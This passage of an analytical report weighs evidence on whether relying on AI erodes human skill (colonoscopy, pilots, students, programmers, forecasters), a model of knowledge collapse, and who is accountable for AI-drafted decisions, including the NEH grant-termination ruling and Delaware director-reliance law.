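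A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same months. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the vacant appointments with patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. The study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so nobody can check this explanation.

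The patients also differed between the two periods. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but had a higher share of men, which raises it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients in the earlier period and 40% in the later one, so the analysis couldn't fully adjust for it. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether every patient examined without AI in the later period was randomly assigned to that group.

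On days when the AI was active, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced. If the AI works as well as the trials suggest, this rate should have risen unless something else changed. A change in patients or workload may have lowered detection on all days, although the shortfall could also be chance. Budzyń and colleagues argue instead that AI seemed to raise detection in the later months, from 22.4% to 25.3%, only because unaided detection had fallen. They suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less vigilant. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

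Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, stressed in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* that the best performers declined most. The centre that started at 39.7%, for example, fell by 12.1 points. Budzyń and his co-authors point out that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three, even if its doctors are as skilled as before. There is also no sign that doctors missed more dangerous growths. They found six cancers before and eight after, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

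Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have got into the habit of searching less carefully because they expected a prompt from the AI. Either change would leave patients examined without AI worse off, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

### Replies and follow-up studies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, but proposed calling it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else. On this view, the change is unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing, working badly or misleading. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk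 and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since provided the best test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

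| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After they lost access to it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. The result for experienced doctors is reassuring but not conclusive. The 95% interval for their odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate is still possible. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. By then they had also been in the study for almost two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

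The two studies also tested doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after people stop using the tool. If so, people who use AI most days but occasionally have to manage without it would be most at risk.

Researchers in Japan who followed colonoscopies for three years report in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that detection without AI did not decline, and that they found no evidence of deskilling. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that, in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suggest that AI draws doctors' attention away from serious growths and towards trivial ones. The Japanese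 team replies that there were only 47 such cancers in all, and that they averaged two centimetres across. Doctors would be unlikely to miss growths that large because of a distracting prompt, so the two groups of patients probably differed to begin with. The dispute still shows a weakness of the detection rate, which counts harmless and dangerous growths equally.

Some lost skills are not worth saving. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Lei et al*, compare AI in endoscopy with the calculator, which may have eroded people's arithmetic but freed them for harder work. They would still protect life-critical skills such as resuscitation.

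### Medicine compared with strategy

| | Screening and colonoscopy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | A laboratory can confirm an adenoma soon after its removal, and most missed breast cancers in the Swedish trial surfaced within two years | Some forecasts resolve in weeks, but the effects of a strategy may take many years |
| Repeated cases | 19 doctors did 1,443 comparable examinations without AI in about six months | A leader makes few major decisions, and no two are alike |
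| Agreed right answers | Pathologists can say whether a growth is an adenoma | Forecasts of stated events have right answers, but choices of aims and trade-offs do not |
| Noticing a decline | Hospitals and registries can track each doctor's detection rate | Most leaders have no comparable score |

The number of cases matters most for detecting deskilling. By the standard formula, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% needs about 825 cases before the change and 825 after it. A minister who made 50 comparable decisions a year would need more than 16 years before the change and as many after it. Even in Poland, the 19 doctors each did too few examinations for Budzyń and colleagues to judge any of them reliably.

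The lack of reports that leaders are losing skill is therefore almost no evidence that they aren't. Hospitals have far more data and have still overlooked large failures. Sánchez describes a commercial system that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how it performed overall. A leader who reads AI drafts one at a time can't tell how well the AI performs overall either.

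But the difficulty of detecting a decline is not evidence that one has occurred. The Polish figure of six points can't be used to estimate any loss among strategists, because finding polyps depends on sustained attention in a task that doctors repeat several times a day. Leaders have never had that much practice at strategy, so they may have less of this kind of skill to lose. Their staffs write estimates and options every week, which makes them more like the endoscopists and more likely than leaders to lose skill.

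The findings on wrong advice carry over better, at least in direction. They appear with images and written cases, with human advisers as well as AI, and among people with long experience or training in AI. A strategic recommendation is also harder to check than a mark on a mammogram. But the doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each case, while a minister can often take days and ask colleagues for a second opinion. She may catch errors they missed if she uses the time to examine the draft's evidence as well as its conclusion.

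The gains should carry over most easily to work that resembles screening, such as searching many reports for early signs of an epidemic or making short-range forecasts that someone later scores. A ministry could run its own version of the Norwegian trial on such forecasts, because its officials can make several hundred in a year and see how they turned out. The medical evidence doesn't show that AI would improve the minister's decision about how much to spend to prevent deaths that might never happen, because none of these trials asked doctors to make that kind of choice.

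## What do people and organisations learn by making their own forecasts?

A ministry may not know which skill it risks losing to AI, unlike a hospital that worries about deskilling. If a health minister's officials stop estimating the chance of an epidemic because an AI system does it better, experienced officials may lose the skill and new recruits may never acquire it. The doctors, buyers and economists who used to argue over the estimate may also stop meeting, and the ministry would then lose a shared understanding of how an epidemic would unfold. The evidence for these losses is strongest for new learners and weakest for shared understanding.

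### What automation did to airline pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with and without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They also navigated without the computer that normally follows the route, and dealt with three instrument failures after the researchers had secretly turned off the usual warnings.

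The pilots could still steer and read their instruments reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They were much worse at navigating. Seven pilots were miles from the point where they should have broken off a failed approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. All but one made at least one of the errors the researchers recorded. When an altimeter began to lag, 12 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had other working altimeters.

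Casner and his co-authors also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Perhaps they lost the skill because they stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating, but people who are easily distracted may also be worse at navigating.

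Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner's team relies on a 1971 study that trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations had deteriorated. An outside expert told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for such expensive simulator work.

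Aviation rules reflect the same difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which demands more thought, after six months. These limits do little to counter reliance on automation, because an airline pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on easily meets them. Many airlines therefore let pilots switch the automation off for practice. Of the 16 pilots in Casner's study, 11 sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director on. His team doubts that this is enough to keep up the habit of reading the instruments, since the flight director still shows pilots how to steer.

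An official who polishes an AI draft is in a similar position. Forecasting is more like navigation than steering because it depends on keeping track of a changing situation and noticing when something doesn't fit. Forecasters could plausibly make errors like the pilots' after a long break, but nobody seems to have tested this. Practice may not prevent such errors, since the pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the others.

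### Learning with the answer at hand

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes skilled. Never-skilling is easier to study because researchers can teach people something new and test them the same day.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised without AI. Others had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or a version that gave hints but withheld the answer. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results,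 relative to the students who had no AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

The ordinary chatbot would have looked like a success to anyone who judged it by the practice problems, and a ministry that looks only at the quality of its papers could make the same mistake. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, so they couldn't be relied on to notice the loss. The tutor's hints removed the harm, but the students who used it did not score higher on the test, even though they solved more than twice as many problems in practice.

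Working adults, like teenagers, can learn less when they use AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic, where the research was done, they had up to 35 minutes to write two features, with or without an AI assistant that could produce the whole answer. They then took a quiz without AI. The AI users averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check a machine's work. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

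The averages hide a large split. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Took the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
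| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began alone and gradually left it to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, the same as those who worked by hand, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who were more curious or able may have ended up in the top rows. Still, the two who took the finished code and then questioned it worked in almost the same way as the four who left everything to the AI, except that they made sure they understood the code.

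The software blogger Goedecke objects that the participants had no reason to spend time learning the library. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible. This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of how well people can learn with AI, but it matters less for understanding what happens in an office, where a junior official with a deadline has much the same incentives. A more serious gap is that the quiz came minutes after the task, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later.

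People can learn to forecast better. In Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), *Developing expert political judgment*, a training module of less than an hour improved forecasts in a series of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence services. The module taught habits such as comparing an event with several classes of similar events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* puts the gain in accuracy over untrained forecasters at 6 to 11% a year. No one seems to have repeated Shen and Tamkin's design with junior analysts, so it is a guess that an analyst who starts from AI drafts would learn less about forecasting than one who starts from a blank page and a mentor's comments.

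### Learning as a group

The best-known case for planning as a way of learning comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a steep rise in the oil price as one possible future, which happened in 1973. Wack and his colleague Arie de Geus later argued that the main benefit was a change in how Shell's managers understood their business, rather than the scenario itself. The claim is plausible, but it comes from people who ran the exercise, and there is no otherwise identical company that faced the same oil shock without scenarios to compare with Shell. Companies whose scenarios missed the next crisis have also had little reason to write about it.

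Harford bases his argument that the process of forecasting matters as well as the number partly on his own work on scenarios. In *Why good forecasters become better people* (2018), he recalls that people find it safer to discuss a contentious issue as a future possibility than to argue about it in the present. If the minister's officials disagree about whether hospitals wasted their last reserve, they may find it easier to talk about what hospitals would do with the next one. An AI draft could supply the possible futures for such a meeting, but the officials would still have to discuss them.

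Researchers can measure the effects of forecasting more directly in tournaments. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes recruited people for a forecasting tournament and, according to Harford, randomly assigned some of them to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the United States would leave the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. After two years, according to Good Judgment, people who actively forecast had less polarised views on policy than those who did not, and they attributed more moderate views to their opponents.

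One possible reason, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), is that people have to examine their beliefs critically to give a probability, which may make them humbler about what they know. Harford connects this with the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they know how a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it. Asking people to explain how a health law works has a similar effect and makes their politics more moderate.

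Random assignment makes this much better evidence than Shell's story, but the summary refers to people who "actively engaged". If the analysis left out those who lost interest, their absence could explain some of the difference. The study also relied on people's reports of their own attitudes. More moderate attitudes are not necessarily more accurate, and Harford notes that centrism is not always a virtue.

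Later student research supervised by Tetlock has not explained the effect. *Does participation in forecasting tournaments promote intellectual humility?* (Lau, 2022) compared 24 superforecasters with 19 subject experts. The superforecasters revised their forecasts more often, but with so few people, this and the other differences examined could be due to chance. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023) randomly assigned 518 members of the public to read either similar or varied forecasts from supposed teammates. Reading varied forecasts did not make people more accurate. Those who read similar forecasts revised their own more often and felt warmer towards conservatives, which counts against the idea that forecasting moderates people by exposing them to disagreement. However, the teammates were invented, so participants never debated their forecasts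 with anyone.

Researchers have measured only a change in individuals' political attitudes. The claim that forecasting together gives an organisation a shared understanding it can use in a crisis still rests on testimony. No one has compared a group that makes a forecast with a group that spends the same hours arguing over an AI's forecast, which is the comparison a minister would need.

### A model of knowledge collapse

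A ministry that loses a skill can hire someone who still has it, unless everyone has lost it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model, with no new data, to examine what could happen if a whole society relies on AI advice.

In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is what a community can share, such as how respiratory viruses spread. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as how many masks this country's hospitals have left. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of context-specific knowledge, and let G turn a precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. A person's expected payoff is

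A × G(X) + B × G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

Here A is the value of general knowledge by itself, and B is the extra value of having context-specific knowledge as well. No term contains G(Y) alone, because Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who sees every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

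Effort produces both kinds at once. An official who counts masks for this year's estimate also finds out how hospitals order them, and others can use that later. The AI in the basic model supplies only the context-specific kind, so

Y = what she already knows + what her effort e reveals + τ

where τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Her own contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her, so she works only to raise Y, and stops when a little more effort would cost her more than it brings. A larger stock of general knowledge makes her findings more useful, and she works harder. A more accurate AI has already told her most of what she would find, and she works less.

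The community's stock of general knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + contribution of everyone's effort) + Σ²

The term Σ² represents change in the world, which makes old knowledge less useful. Suppose Σ² is 1 and the stock of knowledge, X, is 0.5. If everyone's effort contributes 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/(0.5 + 0.5) + 1 = 2, and the stock stays at 0.5. If better AI reduces the contribution to 0.2, the right-hand side is 1/(0.5 + 0.2) + 1 ≈ 2.43, and the stock falls to about 0.41. People then have less reason to make an effort, so the contribution falls again.

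Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). When the stock is already very small and then halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. If the elasticity is 2, people's actual effort only halves, so the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain the stock, and it shrinks to zero.

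When the elasticity is above 4, a community's stock of general knowledge has a tipping point. The community keeps a large stock only if it starts above that point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and if the AI is accurate enough, the community loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI shrinks the stock but does not make it collapse.

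More accurate advice can leave people worse off in both cases. Suppose a decision succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are right, general knowledge is right 80% of the time, and unaided people get the context right 50% of the time. They succeed in 40% of cases (0.8 × 0.5). AI that gets the context right 90% of the time raises this to 72%. But if people then learn so much less that general knowledge is eventually right only 40% of the time, they succeed in 36% of cases, fewer than without the AI. These figures are invented and ignore the effort people save, but the model works the same way. Improving advice helps less when the advice is already good, and losing general knowledge does more harm when there is less of it left. Long-run welfare therefore peaks at some level of accuracy and then falls. This can happen even though each person is right to take the advice, because most of the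 harm from their learning less falls on others.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that if the stock of shared knowledge is too low, a regulator should withhold AI advice completely until the stock recovers, and then permanently limit the advice's accuracy by adding random noise. They also find that better pooling of what people learn raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy, so it can help without restricting AI. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of ways to do this.

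### How much depends on the assumptions

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. In the basic model, collapse requires an elasticity above 4, which would be a very strong reaction, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that compulsory training and professional standards make effort less elastic. The threshold also depends on how closely general learning is tied to learning about one's own case. If general learning responds only half as strongly to effort, in percentage terms, as the basic model assumes, collapse requires an elasticity above 8. If people could contribute to general knowledge entirely separately from their own cases, the mechanism would disappear.

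The basic model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, which is already false in parts of mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues cite AI that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and theorem-proving systems that rely on software to check each step. They therefore extend the model to let AI produce some general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. They expect AI to contribute most where its output can be verified quickly. The effect of a reserve on an epidemic can't be, so the basic model fits strategy better than it fits mathematics.

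Acemoglu and colleagues also make a less obvious assumption about time. They compare policies only by their long-run average, which ignores the benefits people enjoy while knowledge is eroding. If the erosion took fifty years, a government might reasonably care about those benefits and accept more accurate AI than is optimal in the model.

The people in the model also live for a single period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that overlapping generations would change the results on stability, since older people can pass on what they know. But overlapping generations could make matters worse. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Ide in which firms automate entry-level work, and novices then learn less from experts because the two no longer work together. In a ministry, the effect of experienced staff would depend on whether they still had juniors to teach.

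The evidence that the process has begun is limited. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Programmers may be solving fewer problems, or they may be solving them in private chats and internal documents that researchers can't see.

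The incentive problem could be real even if the collapse never comes. An official gets credit for this week's estimate, but much of what she learns from making it will help whoever has her job in five years. If AI drafts the estimate, she has good reason to skip the learning. The model of collapse includes no employer, but a ministry can pay its staff to learn or require them to.

### The case for letting a skill go

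Delegating a forecast saves time that people may put to better use. Kallel and El Louadi point to studies in which AI helped customer-support staff resolve problems faster and professionals write better documents in less time. If such people move on to harder problems and share what they find, general knowledge could grow. Kallel and El Louadi say this could falsify the collapse model, although the studies measured output, not how people used the time they saved. People may not use that time well. Cockpit automation was partly meant to let the pilots concentrate on the progress of the flight, but their minds wandered instead. An official who no longer has to calculate how often epidemics occur will learn more only if she uses the time to study something else, such as how hospitals store masks.

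People can also learn from using AI. The programmers who asked it to explain concepts learned about as much as those who worked by hand, and the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after losing access to AI than before they had it. A ministry that wanted its recruits to learn forecasting could have them make their own forecast first, then ask the AI why its forecast differs from theirs. A lost skill may also be quick to recover if less than an hour of training can improve forecasts by 6% or more, although that gain is far from enough to make someone a superforecaster.

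The hardest argument to answer is that losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Casner's pilots struggled with equipment that used radio beacons on the ground, but that matters only if they will one day have to rely on it. By the same reasoning, a ministry does not need people who can match an AI at short-range forecasts, because it can check the AI's forecasts against events without being able to forecast well itself. When there are no outcomes to check against, as with the effect of a reserve that nobody has yet bought, someone has to judge the draft on its reasoning. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people who have only ever received finished answers will be worst at this kind of judgment.

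The ministry can then decide how much practice to fund in the same way it decides on the reserve. Suppose keeping a few officials in practice costs 200,000 a year, and having them would save 10 million in a year when the system fails or misleads the ministry. Practice is worth funding if the chance of such a year is above 2%. That chance should fall as AI systems improve, and for some skills it will eventually fall below the threshold. But the ministry would need to estimate the chance, and if it had no skilled forecasters left, it would have to rely on the system for that estimate.

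## Who answers for a strategy that an AI drafted?

If the epidemic reserve turns out to be useless, parliament will question the health minister, not the AI system that recommended it. In 2026, one American court similarly held the government responsible for grant cuts that ChatGPT had helped select, and another held a company responsible for carrying out a takeover plan that ChatGPT had helped write. Someone still answers for a strategy that an AI drafted, but that person may be unable to explain it or may have had no real chance to choose a different one.

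To be accountable for a decision, the minister must know enough to explain it, have had the power to decide otherwise, and bear consequences if it goes wrong. Suppose the AI draft reaches her on the morning of the budget meeting with only one option worked out, and nobody in her ministry can reproduce the estimate that the reserve would avert a loss of 600 million. She can't explain the figure. She could refuse to sign, but it is too late to prepare an alternative. If the purchase fails, she may lose her post just as if she had written the draft herself.

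Ministers have always answered for work they did not do or fully understand. But when a civil servant makes an estimate, an inquiry can ask him what he assumed and why. An AI system can also generate an explanation on request, but that text is not a record of how the system reached its answer, as Lane's team stressed about GPT-4's written reasons.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that neither of them can predict what a learning machine will do, even in principle, so it is wrong to hold them morally responsible or legally liable. He also thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, so society would face harms for which nobody is responsible in the usual sense.

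This argument applies better to a system that acts by itself than to an AI draft, which has no effect until someone acts on it. The minister can't predict what the system will write, but she can read it before she signs. The gap would open if she let the system place orders without her approval, and it opens partly whenever the draft contains a mistake she couldn't catch by reading it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a more ordinary problem, that responsibility becomes harder to trace when many people and machines share a task. The minister's draft might combine one company's model, another company's data and the instructions of an official who has since changed jobs.

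*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite failure, in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water in the steam generator. The operators took a full auxiliary tank to mean there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except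 for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring blockage for weeks.

A minister has far more power than those operators had, so if the strategy fails, the blame is more likely to fall on an analyst in her ministry who had an hour to check the draft and whose initials are on the cover sheet.

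Some philosophers reply that there is no responsibility gap. In their view, a machine has no right to act independently, so whoever uses one lends it their authority and accepts responsibility before it acts. Its unpredictability doesn't excuse the user, who knew about it beforehand. Someone who decides by tossing a coin can't predict the result either, but is still responsible for having tossed it.

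The reply is persuasive about a leader who freely chose the tool and could have had it tested, but much less so about the analyst, whose employer chose the tool and set the deadline. It also leaves the minister unable to explain why she valued the averted loss at 600 million.

A leader who is responsible for a strategy also may not feel responsible for it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports that the more people trusted a self-driving car, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take over. They accepted that they were responsible for the car, yet their sense of control over it had no significant influence on whether they intended to intervene. Ministers are in a very different position from drivers, but the finding suggests that the threat of consequences may not be enough to make people check an AI's work.

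### The humanities grants

In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) ruled on a case in which accountability was split among different people. The case concerned the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and museums. In March 2025, two men in their twenties arrived there from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, to end grants that conflicted with the president's priorities. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the agency's staff had not connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and requested an answer of under 120 characters.

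Fox did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The projects ChatGPT marked as DEI included a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. DOGE then terminated more than 1,400 grants, which ACLS (2026), one of the scholarly bodies that sued, describes as the largest such termination in the agency's history.

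By law, the agency's chair had authority over the grants. The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He asked DOGE to spare some grants, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". The termination notices went out under his name, which DOGE staff had typed. When lawyers later showed him some of the reasons, he agreed that they made no sense. McDonald could not explain the decisions, and Fox and Cavanaugh, who had made them, had not learned enough about the grants to justify them.

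The government argued that any discrimination in the classifications was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and the government could not point to any case where Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's answer and kept the grant. She gave the same reply as the philosophers, and held the government as a whole responsible rather than the man whose name was on the letters.

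The ruling doesn't forbid agencies to use AI. McMahon found that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. They would have been just as unlawful if an intern had written the reasons. But two of her findings apply directly to AI drafts:

- Congress gave the power to the chair, so nobody else could exercise it in his name. English law has a similar rule, under which a minister may take advice but must not surrender the decision to the adviser.
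- Officials need to have their reasons when they decide. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which explained how anyone had selected the grants, and McMahon held that she could not properly review the decision on that basis. EU institutions also have to state reasons for their legal acts.

A minister who uses an AI draft can meet both requirements if she makes the choice herself and gives the reasons she actually acted on. Signing first and having the system write a justification when someone sues does not meet them.

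Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, draws a stricter lesson. Ascher, a lawyer, supports using language models to review research, set out competing views and find weaknesses in draft rules, but he thinks agencies should use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. That test is sensible for a list of grants. Applied strictly to strategy, it would rule out any estimate of what a reserve would achieve, even a human expert's, because nobody can confirm such an estimate in advance. Officials can still check the estimate's assumptions and data, and that may be the most anyone can require of them.

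### Directors and the experts they may trust

Company law starts from the same point. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs many large American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do. But directors can't investigate everything, so section 141(e) protects them when they rely on others. According to a summary by Independent Sector (2016), an American association of charities, it covers directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or "any other person". The directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within that other person's expertise, and the company must have chosen the person with reasonable care.

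An AI system is probably not a person on whom directors may legally rely. A 2026 law-firm commentary on Mondaq argues that AI can neither exercise professional judgment nor assume legal responsibility in the legal sense, so directors must rely on the people who use and validate it. An article on JD Supra raises the question of whether directors may rely on AI under California's statute, which lists officers, employees, professional advisers and board committees.

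Suppose a board is deciding whether to build a factory for protective masks, and an AI draft forecasts that demand will double. If the finance director tests the forecast and presents it as part of her analysis, the directors are relying on an officer, and section 141(e) should protect them. If one director instead asks a chatbot the night before and votes based on its answer, no officer or expert has presented anything to him. He is still not automatically liable, because courts generally presume that directors took reasonable care to inform themselves, and defer to their business judgment unless a challenger rebuts that presumption. Evidence that he relied on a single chatbot answer would help a challenger rebut it.

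The argument for extending the protection to AI is that the law lets boards rely on experts because experts know more. If a system has a better forecasting record than the finance director, denying protection pushes boards towards worse advice. The argument against is that directors can question an expert about her assumptions, and the company can dismiss or sue her if she was careless. The present rule lets a board use the better forecast as long as a competent person takes responsibility for it. The rule fails when that person has only passed the forecast along. Delaware protects reliance on competent experts but not "blind reliance" (CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School, 2026).

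Directors must also set up some way of monitoring the company, a duty known as the Caremark duty after the case that established it. According to the same blog, directors who use a machine-learning model for this monitoring need not understand its inner workings, but they must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

These are lawyers' predictions, not settled law. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over AI risk. Lawmakers have not settled the matter either. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to three sections, but none to section 141.

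Putting an AI expert on the board may not solve this problem. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) summarises a law firm's memo, which warns that the other directors may defer to the expert and lose their incentive to learn about AI themselves. In the Turing Institute's exercise, officials who did not understand the technology similarly dropped out of the discussion. The whole board answers for its decisions, but directors who defer to one expert may be less able to explain them.

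### A takeover plan from ChatGPT

A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 in a case about a company that had followed an AI-drafted strategy, although the dispute concerned a contract and not section 141(e). The South Korean games publisher Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million if the studio earned enough. The contract gave the studio's leaders operational control and let Krafton fire them only for cause. By May 2025 Krafton's planning forecast projected an extra payment of $191.8 million, which its chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid.

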